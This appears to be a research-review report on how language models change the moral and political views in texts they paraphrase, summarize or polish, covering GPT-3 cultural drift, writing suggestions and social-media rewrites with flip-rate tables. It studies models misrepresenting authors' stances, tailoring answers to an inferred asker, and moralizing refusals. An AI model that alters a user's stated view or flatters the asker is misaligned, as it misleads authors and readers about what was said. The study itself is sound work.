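# How language models change moral and political views when they restate them

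## What counts as a changed view, and how a change is measured

People now use large language models for a good deal of ordinary writing, such as summarizing an article, polishing a post or shortening a letter. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which writing tasks made up more than 40% of the work-related use of ChatGPT between July 2024 and June 2025. Some of these texts state a moral or political view. A restatement is a text in which a model paraphrases, summarizes or edits a view that someone else has stated. Readers will usually assume that it matches what the original author thinks. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether it does, and whether any changes move the view toward positions that the models already favor.

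Suppose a member of a congregation writes: "Divorce is wrong. God joined husband and wife, and no one has the right to undo it." She asks a model to make this clearer for a newsletter and gets back: "Many couples find that a lasting commitment is good for them and their children, though every marriage is different." The new version keeps the topic and has a kind tone, but it replaces her claim that divorce is wrong with a claim that many couples find staying together good for their families.

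Several changes have happened at once here. Each of the following restatements makes only one. "Divorce is usually a mistake" weakens the view but stays on the same side. "Divorce is wrong because it harms the couple and their children" keeps the verdict at full strength but changes the reason from divine command to wellbeing. "Divorce is wrong, except where one spouse is violent" adds a caveat that she never wrote. "God joins husband and wife" keeps her reason but omits her verdict. "Divorce is sometimes the right choice" reverses the verdict.

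Most authors would notice a reversed verdict, but a replaced reason is easier to miss. For a religious author it may also be the more serious loss, because a person who objects to divorce only on grounds of wellbeing has no objection left when a divorce makes everyone happier. Replacing the reason can also give the view a political lean. Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of moral intuition, sorts moral concerns into a handful of types, and *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) summarizes survey evidence that liberals score higher on care and fairness, and conservatives on loyalty, authority and purity. A restatement that replaces God's command with the children's welfare moves from authority to care without changing the verdict. The theory does not show whether models do this often, but it does give a reason not to treat the change as neutral.

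In this report, drift means any difference between the view in the original and the view in the restatement. Some drift is unavoidable, because a summary has to leave things out. It is harder to tell whether the drift has a consistent direction and, if so, whether that direction comes from the model.

### The positions a model takes when nobody asks it to take a side

Default values are the moral, political or cultural positions that a model tends to express when nobody has asked it to take a side. Researchers usually measure them by giving the model a questionnaire written for people. Some of these questionnaires ask directly about divorce, including the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center polls. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) uses both sources and compares each country's answers with the probability a model assigns to the statement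 that divorce is morally justifiable.

Language models mostly give left-of-center answers on American politics. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all six leaned left on all three. The models' answers to 1,540 Pew items showed a modest tilt, falling closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' 57 to 63% of the time. That share rose to 75 to 82% on the 293 items that divide the parties most. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used role-played scenarios instead, and seven of its eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal).

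The eighth was Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at −7.81, a score too variable to distinguish from zero. Grok is the usual exception in this literature, but the studies that *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reviews disagree on whether it leans left like most models or is the only one that leans right. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of the 2026 Swedish election, Grok opposed a third legal gender, while the other five models on average supported one. Timoneda (2026) found in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that Grok 4.3 was significantly more conservative than Grok 3. Any claim that "models lean left" should therefore specify the model and the date.

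Outside party politics, *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) summarizes studies of survey answers, which repeatedly find that models resemble the United States or other Western countries, even when the question is in another language. Researchers have studied religion less. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models whether religion should play a role in organizing social life and politics. Seven said no, but five of the nine reversed their answer on at least one of three paraphrases of the question. This suggests that several models have no settled position on this issue to measure.

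That instability is general. When Törnberg and Schimmel added a sentence to each of the 500 most partisan Pew items identifying the asker as a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. Identifying the asker as a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93%. The increase was smaller partly because the share was already high. But when the researchers asked the models which answer an unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic-leaning option 75% of the time. A question that doesn't identify the asker may therefore not be neutral, and a model's "default" position may partly reflect a guess about who is asking.

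The wording of a question can change a model's answer even when nobody states an identity. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models matched questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Swapping the terms reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models (models whose internal parameters anyone can download) and in 4.2% for three closed ones. These terms are not exact synonyms, so some shift may be justified. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) found that rewrites that do preserve meaning also changed models' political judgments. Larger models reversed their judgments less often but shifted more often to a neutral or uncertain answer.

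The measured view also depends on the format of the answer. For the open-weight models in the Macmillan-Scott experiment, multiple-choice answers and free text on the same question correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side in 70.6% of cases. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, collected posts by politicians from 23 countries and had models choose a label for each post, reply to it, and comment on it. In Gemma 3 12B, the one model they checked for consistency, all three methods gave the same stance only 48.9% of the time, even among posts where its multiple-choice answers were steady.

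Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models a standard voter questionnaire and found the usual lean, with models agreeing most with the left and least with the right. He then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referenda and had them vote. In this test they agreed most with parties of the center and center-right, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes, though a comparison of eight models could have missed a weak relationship. Anyone who claims that a restatement moved "toward the model's values" therefore needs to specify whether those values were measured by questionnaire answers or by referendum votes.

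The result can also depend on how researchers treat refusals and how they generate the model's answers. In Timoneda's 7,500 scripted conversations, Google's Gemma declined to take a position on abortion for every kind of user, while Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else. All the systems readily sided with the user about pineapple on pizza, so the refusals on abortion don't reflect an inability to state a view. Averaging only the answered questions would hide those refusals. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tested small, older models that wrote out a justification before each answer. A model from the French company Mistral came about as close to American public opinion as Western countries are to one another when its words were sampled with some randomness. The same model landed further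 from Americans than Iranians are when the program always chose the most likely next word.

### Signed change, and why both sides need testing

A stance is the position a text takes toward a proposition, from strong agreement to strong disagreement. To compare two texts it helps to put stances on a scale, and Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, use one that runs from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). The signed change is then

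signed change = restated score − original score.

A positive value means that the restatement is more favorable to the proposition than the original was, and a negative value means that it is less favorable. For example, if the churchgoer's statement scores 0.05 on the proposition "divorce is morally acceptable" and the restatement "divorce is usually a mistake" scores 0.25, the signed change is +0.20. If the restatement is instead "divorce is sometimes the right choice" and scores 0.65, the signed change is +0.60 and the text has crossed the midpoint, which is called flipping. "Divorce is wrong because it harms the couple and their children" would still score about 0.05, so its signed change would be about zero, even though it replaces the author's reason. Changes in reasons need a separate check because a stance score measures only the verdict and its force.

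A single signed change is weak evidence of a model's lean. Suppose a model restates two texts on the same issue, one in favor, scored at 0.80, and one against, scored at 0.20. Three outcomes are worth comparing.

| Restated scores | Change in the text in favor | Change in the text against | Average change | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.30 | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 | Moderation |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | Polarization |
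| 0.86 and 0.26 | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.06 | Directional drift |

Moderation weakens a view and polarization strengthens it, but neither changes which side the view is on. In the first two rows, the model treats opponents alike, making both milder or both fiercer. Directional drift means that texts from both sides move toward the same side, which happens only in the last row. It is the only pattern in the table that favors one side of the dispute, but someone looking for large distortions would miss it because its individual changes are the smallest.

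Testing texts from only one side cannot show which kind of change a model is making. If a text against the proposition rises from 0.20 to 0.26, the model may be softening all views or pulling them all toward "in favor". If a text in favor rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the cause may be polarization or directional drift. A larger sample does not help if every text comes from the same side. If a thousand conservative essays all come back milder, the model may lean liberal, or it may soften liberal essays too.

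The average can mislead too. If the pair moves to 0.78 and 0.34, the changes are −0.02 and +0.14, and the average is +0.06, exactly as in the last row of the table. But here the texts have moved toward each other, with most of the moderation on one side. This may be just as unfair to the people on that side, but it is a different behavior and might need a different remedy. A study therefore has to report the change for each side as well as the average.

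A text that scores 0.97 on this scale has almost no room to become more favorable, so strongly worded originals tend to look moderated. Measurement error has the same effect, because texts chosen for their extreme scores will on average score less extremely the second time, even if nobody has edited them. Experimenters can address this by matching the two sides for initial strength, or by scoring a set of unedited texts twice for comparison. A text that starts at 0.5 doesn't favor either side, so it has no stance to weaken or strengthen. Liu and colleagues sort stances into five categories, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and count how many stay the same. They call the movement of neutral texts to one side "deviation from neutrality".

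### Who or what assigns the score

Everything above depends on scoring each text correctly. Experimenters have used four kinds of reader to do this, and they make different kinds of errors.

A stance classifier is a program trained on labeled texts to score which side a new text takes. It costs little to run and applies one fixed rule to every text, so it suits experiments with thousands of restatements. Tsirtsis and colleagues built classifiers of this kind. However, a classifier's score can change with phrasing alone. *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Digital Social Media* (2026) describes a program that keeps rewording a post until a classifier changes its verdict. After two rounds, a classifier scored a post against atheism as in favor of it, although the post's meaning had stayed the same. Classifiers seemed to react more to cues such as hedges than to what the post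 claimed. Because the program is designed to find rewordings that change the verdict, its successes do not show how often ordinary rewording does so. But a model that polishes texts changes their phrasing in regular ways, and a classifier could score those changes as a consistent shift in stance.

Model judges are language models that researchers use to label or score texts. They can follow an argument and, with the right instructions, look for a missing reason or a new caveat, which a classifier that outputs one number cannot do. In spot checks for the Osman study, human annotators accepted 31 of 35 labels for direct replies and 28 of 35 for comments. The three judges in the Macmillan-Scott study all confirmed the direction of every wording effect, but their estimates of how often free-text answers from the open-weight models switched sides ranged from 7.8% to 20.5%. Model judges therefore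 seem more reliable for detecting whether the average moved than for counting how many texts switched sides.

The deeper worry is that a judge may share the lean of the model it judges. A constant bias would not affect the measured change. If the judge scores every text 0.05 too low, a move from 0.20 to 0.26 is recorded as 0.15 to 0.21, and the signed change is still +0.06. But the measurement is wrong if the judge misreads only the restatement. A similar judge may see no position in phrases that carry the model's default values ("every marriage is different"), score the restated text at 0.20, and miss the drift. Researchers try to guard against this by adding a second check. Timoneda used two judges from different developers and compared them with human coding. Alali and colleagues had Grok-3-mini check the labels of another model, though both were also among the nine models under test.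 Using a judge from a different developer is only partial protection, because similar judges can make the same mistake. On the Swiss questionnaire, Barmettler found that leading models agreed with one another 92.3% of the time on average, more than politicians within a single party did (88.6%).

Outside human readers do not share a model's training, and restatements are meant for human readers. But they are slow and expensive, so they tend to check only samples, such as 200 answers in the Macmillan-Scott study and 60 labels in the Alali study. They also disagree with each other. Two annotators in the Osman study, asked only whether posts were controversial, reached a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Readers' own views can also affect their judgment. A secular reader may find "lasting commitment is good for families" a fair paraphrase of the churchgoer's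 statement because the missing part meant least to that reader.

The author can also judge whether a restatement changed her view, and only she knows which reason mattered and whether she would accept a caveat. Her judgment has two weaknesses. Because she knows what she meant, she may read that meaning into a sentence where a stranger would not find it. Her view may also have changed in the process. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which writing with a model's help shifted the opinions people expressed without their noticing. Her approval shows that she is willing to sign the restatement, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that the restatement matches what she thought beforehand.

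### Why a match with the model's own view needs its own test

Directional drift, even when measured well, does not by itself show that a model is moving texts toward its own default views, because signed change only compares one text with another. A model that tends to sound positive would shift texts toward "in favor" on every topic, and if the topics were all progressive causes, this would look like a progressive lean. Testing propositions that point in opposite political directions can distinguish a positive habit from a political lean. The Swedish study included two such proposals, adding a third legal gender and repealing the existing gender recognition law. Grok opposed the first and strongly supported the second, so a general tendency to say yes cannot explain its answers. The other models on average supported both, which is harder to interpret as a consistent political lean.

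To show that drift matches a model's own positions, researchers have to ask the model directly for its position on each issue, measure the drift on the same issues in a separate experiment, and see whether the two rise and fall together across issues and models. Tsirtsis and colleagues did this and found a moderate correlation of 0.41. Atheism was an exception, because the models spoke well of it when asked but still tended to shift people's posts against it. A similar mismatch may occur in summaries. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) had models summarize equal numbers of left, center and right-leaning news articles. Right-leaning content filled about half or more of the summaries by Llama-3 models, compared with a third in an even split, although most language models score on the left in questionnaires. A questionnaire score is a reason to suspect drift in a certain direction on a certain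 issue, but researchers have to check the restatements to confirm it.

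## Texts from outside the American mainstream

In 2021 an international group of seven researchers asked GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced the year before, to summarize political and moral texts from several countries. Because more than 93% of GPT-3's training text was in English, they suspected that the model would substitute values that most Americans hold for values that most Americans don't. Their paper, *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (Johnson, Panai and colleagues, 2022), is an early statement of the problem and has memorable examples, but the evidence is weaker than those examples suggest.

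The researchers had ties to more than ten countries and spoke six languages between them. They each picked texts from places they knew, favoring texts with a clear value that ran against majority opinion in the United States. They used two of OpenAI's ready-made prompts, one that placed "tl;dr" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after the text and one that asked for an explanation suited to a second grader, a child of about seven. They ran each test three to five times, read the outputs together and decided whether the central value had changed. If it had, they checked the World Values Survey and other polls to see whether the new value was closer to American opinion. Almost every set of runs had at least one output with a changed value, and more often two or three.

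### What GPT-3 did to the texts

Australia's firearms law, passed after a gunman killed 35 people in 1996, makes owning a gun a privilege that depends on public safety. GPT-3 clearly flipped this position in one summary, writing that the government would eventually take away every gun, that Australians would no longer be allowed to defend themselves, and that they should lobby against the law.

The German text came from a 2015 speech in which Chancellor Angela Merkel described the exhaustion and fear of people fleeing Syria, Eritrea and northern Iraq. She said the principles for dealing with them came from Germany's constitution. GPT-3 returned three numbered sentences in favor of limiting immigration, the second "for humanitarian reasons". The French text, from a 2003 report by an official commission, praised secularism as a value that most citizens hold dear. In one summary, GPT-3 described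 the French government as undemocratic and afraid of Islamism.

The Philippine constitution calls marriage an inviolable institution, and the country does not allow divorce. GPT-3's outputs focused instead on the need for marriage to be heterosexual. As with the churchgoer's statement about divorce, they kept the topic but lost the claim about permanence, though here another conservative claim replaced it. The group also used a passage from a United Nations convention that gives women and men the same right to decide how many children to have and when, and reported that the outputs leaned "pro-life".

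GPT-3 preserved the values in some texts. Its version of a speech by Tarana Burke, who founded the #MeToo movement, still defended women's rights against sexual violence. It did best on a draft recommendation about AI and climate change from UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. It also preserved a Colombian Indigenous manifesto against neoliberalism, but mainly because it kept repeating the input, even when the researchers changed the settings. That result provides little evidence of what happens when a model rewords such a text.

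Gun rights, limits on immigration, opposition to abortion and an insistence on heterosexual marriage are all positions of American conservatives, so the shift found in GPT-3 was to the right. Most recent models give left-of-center answers on questionnaires, which would suggest a shift to the left. An "American accent" could therefore mean quite different things in different models, and GPT-3's direction is a poor guide to that of its successors.

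### Whether the new values were American

The polls that the group cites often do not show that the new value was the dominant American one. On guns, only 47% of Americans put the right to own them ahead of controlling ownership. In the World Values Survey, 69.5% of Americans preferred freedom to security, but so did 51.2% of Australians. On immigration, the group compares the 32% of Americans who thought it increased unemployment with the 49.9% of Germans who disagreed. These are opposite answers, so the gap between them does not measure a difference between the countries.

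GPT-3 repeated a passage in which Simone de Beauvoir mocks the male ideal of a woman who resists just enough to be conquered, and then added that the text was a call for rape. Johnson and colleagues connect this to a poll in which 25% of Americans, but only 8% of French people, agreed that women often invent or exaggerate claims of abuse or rape. But people who believe this would presumably be slower to see a call for rape in the passage, so the poll counts against the connection.

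A more basic problem is that most of the texts defended positions on the left in American politics, such as gun control, feminism, gay rights and the admission of refugees, so even random reversals would have produced conservative summaries. To show that GPT-3 pulls texts toward American views, a study would also need foreign texts to the right of American opinion, and American texts on both sides of the same issues. The Philippine constitution is the clearest example of a foreign text to the right of American opinion, and GPT-3 did not turn it into a defense of divorce, which is legal throughout the United States.

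Johnson and colleagues say that the shift was often smaller when the author was American. That would support their explanation, but they give no counts, and GPT-3 distorted one of their American texts as badly as any other. It repeatedly reduced Malcolm X's 1964 speech "The Ballot or the Bullet" to the claim that the Democrats are the party of the Ku Klux Klan.

Nobody scored the outputs blind. The people who picked texts whose values differed from American opinion also helped judge whether the summaries had become more American, and some of those judgments are open to dispute. A Spanish minister's speech described feminists and the gay rights movement as allies, and GPT-3 generated the claim that gay rights were not a feminist cause. The researchers linked this to American distrust of the women's movement. But the same output includes criticism of the Spanish government for cutting the budget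 for combating male violence and ignoring feminists' demands, which sounds more like a dispute within the Spanish left.

GPT-3 also made many errors that have no obvious connection with values. It struggled to write Lithuanian at all, and its summary of a speech about Soviet deportations included the meaningless phrase "punishments of respect". A model that makes such errors will sometimes lose an author's view by accident.

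The prompts may account for more of the changes. Early GPT-3 had little training in following instructions and mostly continued a text with words that were likely to come next. The "tl;dr" prompt did not include an instruction to keep the author's meaning. On the web, a hostile comment often follows an official document, and the warning about Australian guns reads like such a comment, including its appeal to contact representatives. GPT-3 may have been producing a typical reaction to the law instead of a summary of it. That reaction would still be informative about the model's training text, but producing it is a different failure from misreporting a view when asked to restate it.

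### The recount of 2026

In her University of Sydney doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) went back to the raw outputs and gave counts for several texts. She reports six to twelve runs for most tests, compared with three to five in the earlier paper, possibly because that paper counted each prompt separately.

| Source text | Runs | Runs that kept the value | What happened in the others |
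|---|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms law | 6 | 4 | One reversed the value and one blamed the Greens |
| Beauvoir, *The Second Sex* | 9 | 3 | Six changed it, for example into a claim that dangerous men attract women |
| Merkel on refugees | 20 | 5 | Ten changed it and five were nonsensical or irrelevant |
| French report on secularism | 12 | 1 | Most changed it to some degree |
| UN convention on women | 8 | 7 | One dismissed the UN's opinions about women as all bad |

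GPT-3 kept the value in 20 of these 55 runs. This rate can't be generalized, because the group looked for texts that would cause trouble and Johnson offers her examples as illustrations. But the counts do show which examples were typical. The best-known one, the reversal of the firearms law, happened in only one of six runs. Johnson rightly argues that even a rare reversal matters in a system with many users, but this is an argument about harm and doesn't show a consistent lean.

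The secularism result is much harder to explain by chance, because only one summary in twelve kept the original idea of secularism as a source of unity and freedom. Even here, the direction of the change is unclear. One summary in English portrayed the French state as the danger, while one in French claimed that many people see Muslims as a threat to France. Johnson attributes both to American arguments about religion and security. The second could as easily come from French nationalist arguments. If so, the language of the prompt mattered as well as the overall mix of training data.

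Some of the Merkel outputs changed her reasons but kept her conclusion. In one, GPT-3 kept the duty to help refugees but justified this by saying that they might become dangerous if treated badly. A reader who checked only whether the summary favored helping refugees would have missed the change. The excerpt also shows how much the scoring depended on interpretation. Merkel does not say there how many people Germany should admit, so the researchers had to infer part of her position from what they knew of her policy.

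The 2022 paper reported a "pro-life" lean in the outputs for the UN convention, but in the recount Johnson found that seven of eight outputs kept the text's value. One of the seven was "The right to an abortion is a human right", although the excerpt never mentions abortion. If that output drifted at all, it drifted toward the American left. The earlier claim about this text is therefore not good evidence of conservative drift, even though abortion was one of the few issues on which the researchers could cite a majority of Americans on the conservative side. In the World Values Survey, 61.8% of American respondents chose 1 to 5 on a ten-point scale where 1 meant that abortion is never justified.

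Johnson suggests that the UN and UNESCO texts kept their meaning because many countries had negotiated the wording. She may be right, but two texts are little evidence, and the UNESCO outputs are less faithful than she allows. The original requires everyone involved in AI to obey environmental law and reduce its carbon footprint. GPT-3 described AI as a "game changer for conservation" with a bright future, and some outputs added that AI's energy use needed attention. These outputs omit most of the obligation, so Johnson counted a case of moderation as a success. Comparing negotiated texts with single-author texts on the same subjects would test her explanation.

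The thesis does not repeat the summarizing test on any later model. OpenAI was updating GPT-3 while the group worked, and that version no longer exists, so nobody can rerun the original experiment. Johnson states that the results do not generalize to current systems. Another chapter examines PaLM, a Google model from 2022, but uses questions from the World Values Survey instead of texts to restate. In the journal version, *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) claim evidence that drift can overwrite values along "predictable cultural axes". The counts support the claim that drift can do this, but not that it is predictable. Testing that would require naming the expected direction for each text in advance and having blind readers score the results. The source texts are public, so this would be easy to do with a current model.

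### Indian and American writers with a model's suggestions

Unlike the GPT-3 study, a later experiment had a control group, but it tested suggestions made to people as they wrote, not restatement. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had lived in their own country all their lives. Each wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. A random subset of 36 Indians and 29 Americans saw suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed and could accept them with one key. The rest wrote unaided.

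The researchers converted each essay into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared essays on the same topic. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, where 1 is the maximum. To see which group's writing had changed, they compared each country's assisted essays with the other country's unaided ones. With suggestions, Indians' essays came 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American essays, and Americans' essays came 0.12 closer to unaided Indian ones.

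Both groups moved, and the Indians moved further, but both effects are small. The gap between them may have arisen because the Indians used more of the model's text. The model's words made up 53% of the average Indian essay and 42% of the average American one, and people who accept more of a model's text will sound more like it. Agarwal and colleagues treat the heavier use as part of the finding, because people in different cultures may rely on such tools to different degrees. That is reasonable if the question is what happens in practice, but it leaves open whether the same amount of assistance would change Indian writing more. The significance tests also treat 6,960 pairs of essays as independent, although all of them come from 472 essays, so the results look more certain than they are.

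The evidence that style changed is fairly good. A program that guessed each writer's country was right 90.6% of the time on unaided essays and 83.5% on assisted ones. On the leave emails, which didn't require naming a dish or a festival, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Indians used a narrower range of words than Americans when writing unaided, but this difference disappeared with suggestions. Corrected grammar does not seem to explain the change, since errors fell by similar amounts in both groups.

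It is much less clear whether the content changed. The model's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, yet about the same share of Indians wrote about Christmas without suggestions (3 of 24) as with them (5 of 36). The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the number of Indian essays about sushi rose from zero to three. Indian public figures fell from 54% of choices to 44%, which could easily be chance in groups this small. Agarwal and colleagues call this evidence limited.

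Their examples from essays on Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, come closest to restated belief. One Indian who wrote unaided described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family. An assisted writer described a pleasant family occasion with lamps, fireworks, sweets, gifts, new clothes and "happiness and warmth", but no worship, much as the wellbeing of families replaced God in the churchgoer's case. But different people wrote these two essays, and the second writer may never have meant to mention worship. An experiment on restatement can show whether the model removed it, because the experiment starts with a text in which the author has already mentioned worship.

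This effect might also be weaker when a model restates a text. In a preliminary check, GPT-4o made Western suggestions by default but switched to Indian ones once the existing text established an Indian setting. A model that polishes a finished essay on Diwali has that setting from the start. The experiment did not measure moral views, so it cannot show whether the setting would also protect them. The researchers included the leave email to bring out cultural values, but they measured only its style.

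### Religious teaching and texts in other languages

A limited search found no experiment that compared a sermon, religious ruling or passage of scripture with a model's restatement of it. The nearest direct evidence is the drift against atheism in the posts Tsirtsis and colleagues studied, but those posts argue about a belief instead of teaching one.

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) tested how models answer questions about religious conversion. The researchers posed as people thinking of converting from one religion to another, then reversed the pair and compared how positive the answers were. The models consistently treated some religions differently from others. The researchers decline to call this bias, because religions differ in how open they are to converts and how much they require of converts. The result is a good reason to compare how models restate the views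 of several religions, but we can't predict from it what that comparison would find.

*When AI Is Your Pastor* (2026) describes a benchmark of Christian doctrine and pastoral advice whose scoring rules would suit a test of restatement. The rules separate beliefs on which Christians must agree, such as the Trinity and the bodily resurrection, from matters on which faithful Christians may differ. An answer should not treat the first kind as optional preferences, and one that denies them cannot earn a high score, even if it is eloquent. If a model turned "Christ rose from the dead" into "many Christians find hope in the resurrection", a stance score might barely change, since both sentences are favorable to Christianity. Under these rules, however, the restatement would lose marks for presenting a core claim as a source of comfort.

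The GPT-3 study offers only hints about texts in other languages. The model handled French and Spanish adequately but did worse the further a language was from English, so the researchers tested Lithuanian texts mainly in English translation. Translation complicates any such experiment because it is also a form of restatement. If an English summary of an Arabic ruling is milder than the original, either the translation or the summarizing may have weakened it. To find out which, the experimenter also needs a summary in Arabic and readers fluent enough to compare both summaries with the original.

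## Social media posts rewritten under an instruction to keep their meaning

The GPT-3 study mostly used texts from one side of American politics, and its prompts never asked the model to keep the author's meaning. Tsirtsis and colleagues avoided both problems by giving nine models human-written texts from both sides of 13 contested topics and telling them to preserve what each author meant. A program scored every text before and after rewriting. On most topics the models moved texts in one direction, and some rewrites ended up on the other side of the issue. This is good evidence that rewriting shifts texts in a particular direction, but weaker evidence that the shift is political, partly because several models made posts about both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump more favorable to the candidate.

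### The texts and the instructions

Eight of the nine models are open-weight, have 8 to 70 billion parameters, and come from the Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen and GPT families. The ninth, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, is proprietary.

The texts came from two existing datasets in which people had labeled each text by stance. SemEval-2016 contains Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Clinton and Trump. For each post, the models received three separate requests: to improve it, to make it more engaging, and to write a more polished version. The UKP corpus contains single sentences from the web about abortion, cloning, the death penalty, gun control, marijuana legalization, the minimum wage, nuclear energy and school uniforms. For each sentence, the models received three differently worded requests to draft a post from it. Each model answered each request five times, so it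 produced 15 rewrites per text.

A system prompt, the standing instruction that a platform places ahead of the user's request, told the models to make posts clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning" and to keep them to two or three sentences. Many of the originals are a single short sentence, so a model has to add something to reach that length. The request to improve a tweet did not name the topic or say which side the author was on. The experiment therefore tests the kind of instruction that an "improve my post" button might use, rather than how well a model can preserve a view when that is its main task.

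Some of the originals also don't state the author's position. One UKP sentence labeled "against abortion" says only that women who end their first pregnancy are five times as likely to have ectopic pregnancies later. A model could keep that statistic, add a line about access to good medical care, and produce a post that seems to support abortion rights. That would still be drift, but it is easier to understand than reversing a position the author stated explicitly.

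Models sometimes refused to edit offensive posts, and the researchers removed those replies. Refusals made up less than 2% of replies on the Twitter task for every model except gpt-oss-20b, which refused 8.9% of the time. The researchers counted a reply as an edit if it could itself pass as a social media post, even when it moralized. If a model answered a sexist tweet with a post urging people to respect women, they would record a tweet against feminism as having been edited into one in favor of it. Some of the recorded changes of side may therefore be refusals of this kind.

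### How the classifiers turn a text into a number

The scores come from five classifiers per topic, each built on a different embedding model. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers prompted these models to focus on whether a text supports or opposes the topic, since otherwise two opposing tweets about feminism might get similar lists just because they share a topic.

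Each classifier then works in three steps. It averages the embeddings of all the human texts with the label "in favor", and does the same for those with the label "against". It measures how similar a new text is to each average. Finally, it converts the two similarities, *f* for "in favor" and *a* for "against", into a confidence between 0 and 1:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(f − a)/T)).

*T* is a constant that sets how sharply the confidence changes with small differences between *f* and *a*. The researchers chose it for each classifier and topic using 20 held-out texts from each side. If *f* is 0.62, *a* is 0.60 and *T* is 0.02, the confidence is 0.73. If *f* and *a* are equal, the confidence is 0.5. The text's final score is an average of the five confidences, weighted toward the classifiers that did better on the held-out texts.

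This number measures how confident the classifiers are about which side a text is on, which can differ from how strongly the author holds the view. A classifier might give "Divorce is usually a mistake" about the same score as "Divorce is an abomination", because the first is mild but clear. A sarcastic joke from a fierce opponent might score close to the middle. When a rewrite raises the score from 0.70 to 0.96, the model may have made the view stronger or only easier to recognize.

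The ensemble agreed with the human labels on 90.1% of the UKP sentences and 86.6% of the tweets. Agreement was lowest on feminism (81.6%) and gun control (82.6%), two of the topics with the largest apparent drift. These figures are probably a little high, because most of the texts they are based on were also used to compute the averages that define the two sides.

### What the average change leaves out

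For each rewrite, the researchers calculated the signed change. They then fitted a mixed-effects model for each topic and language model:

change = intercept + effect of original side + effect of this text + effect of this request wording + noise.

The statistical model includes the last two effects because 15 rewrites of one tweet are not 15 independent pieces of evidence. If an odd tweet changes in every rewrite, the model attributes the change to that tweet instead of counting it 15 times as evidence of a general tendency.

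Tsirtsis and colleagues interpret the intercept as the average change across both sides. That is right if the statistical model codes the two sides symmetrically, for example as −½ and +½. Suppose posts against feminism rise by 0.02 on average and posts in favor rise by 0.10. The intercept is then 0.06, and the effect of the original side is 0.08. If "against" were coded as 0 and "in favor" as 1, the intercept would be 0.02, the average change for posts against feminism alone. Under either coding, the intercept can be positive even if only one side moved up.

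The main analysis covers only tweets, up to 200 per side for each topic, all of which the classifiers had placed on the correct side. It also excludes every rewrite that changed sides, on the grounds that few users would share a post that contradicts them. This is a sensible way to study changes that a user might overlook. But if most of the excluded rewrites moved in the same direction, the analysis loses the largest changes in that direction and its average understates the drift. For Ministral-3-8B, it excludes 59% of rewrites of tweets against feminism but only about 1% of rewrites of tweets in favor.

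For Gemma-3-12B, the intercept was positive on every Twitter topic except atheism, where it was negative. All six of its 95% credible intervals (ranges that contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right) excluded zero. Results were broadly similar for the other models and the drafting task, though a few combinations of model and topic showed no clear drift. The overall pattern also held when the researchers added the flipped rewrites back to the analysis.

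### How often rewrites changed sides

The flip rates show the size of the effect more concretely than the intercepts do. The table compares GPT-5.6-luna, which had some of the lowest rates, with Ministral-3-8B, which had some of the highest. The first six rows cover improved tweets, and the rest cover posts that the models drafted from web sentences.

| Topic | GPT-5.6-luna: against → in favor | GPT-5.6-luna: in favor → against | Ministral-3-8B: against → in favor | Ministral-3-8B: in favor → against |
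|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 18.8% | 0.9% | 59.4% | 1.2% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 14.9% | 0.6% | 50.1% | 3.5% |
| Abortion (tweets) | 5.6% | 0.9% | 16.7% | 3.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 2.3% | 0.5% | 15.6% | 4.4% |
| Donald Trump | 3.6% | 2.7% | 12.4% | 9.4% |
| Atheism | 3.6% | 1.5% | 3.6% | 19.3% |
| Gun control | 20.8% | 0.6% | 32.0% | 2.7% |
| Abortion (sentences) | 18.6% | 2.2% | 33.2% | 3.3% |
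| Marijuana legalization | 14.8% | 1.2% | 33.3% | 1.7% |
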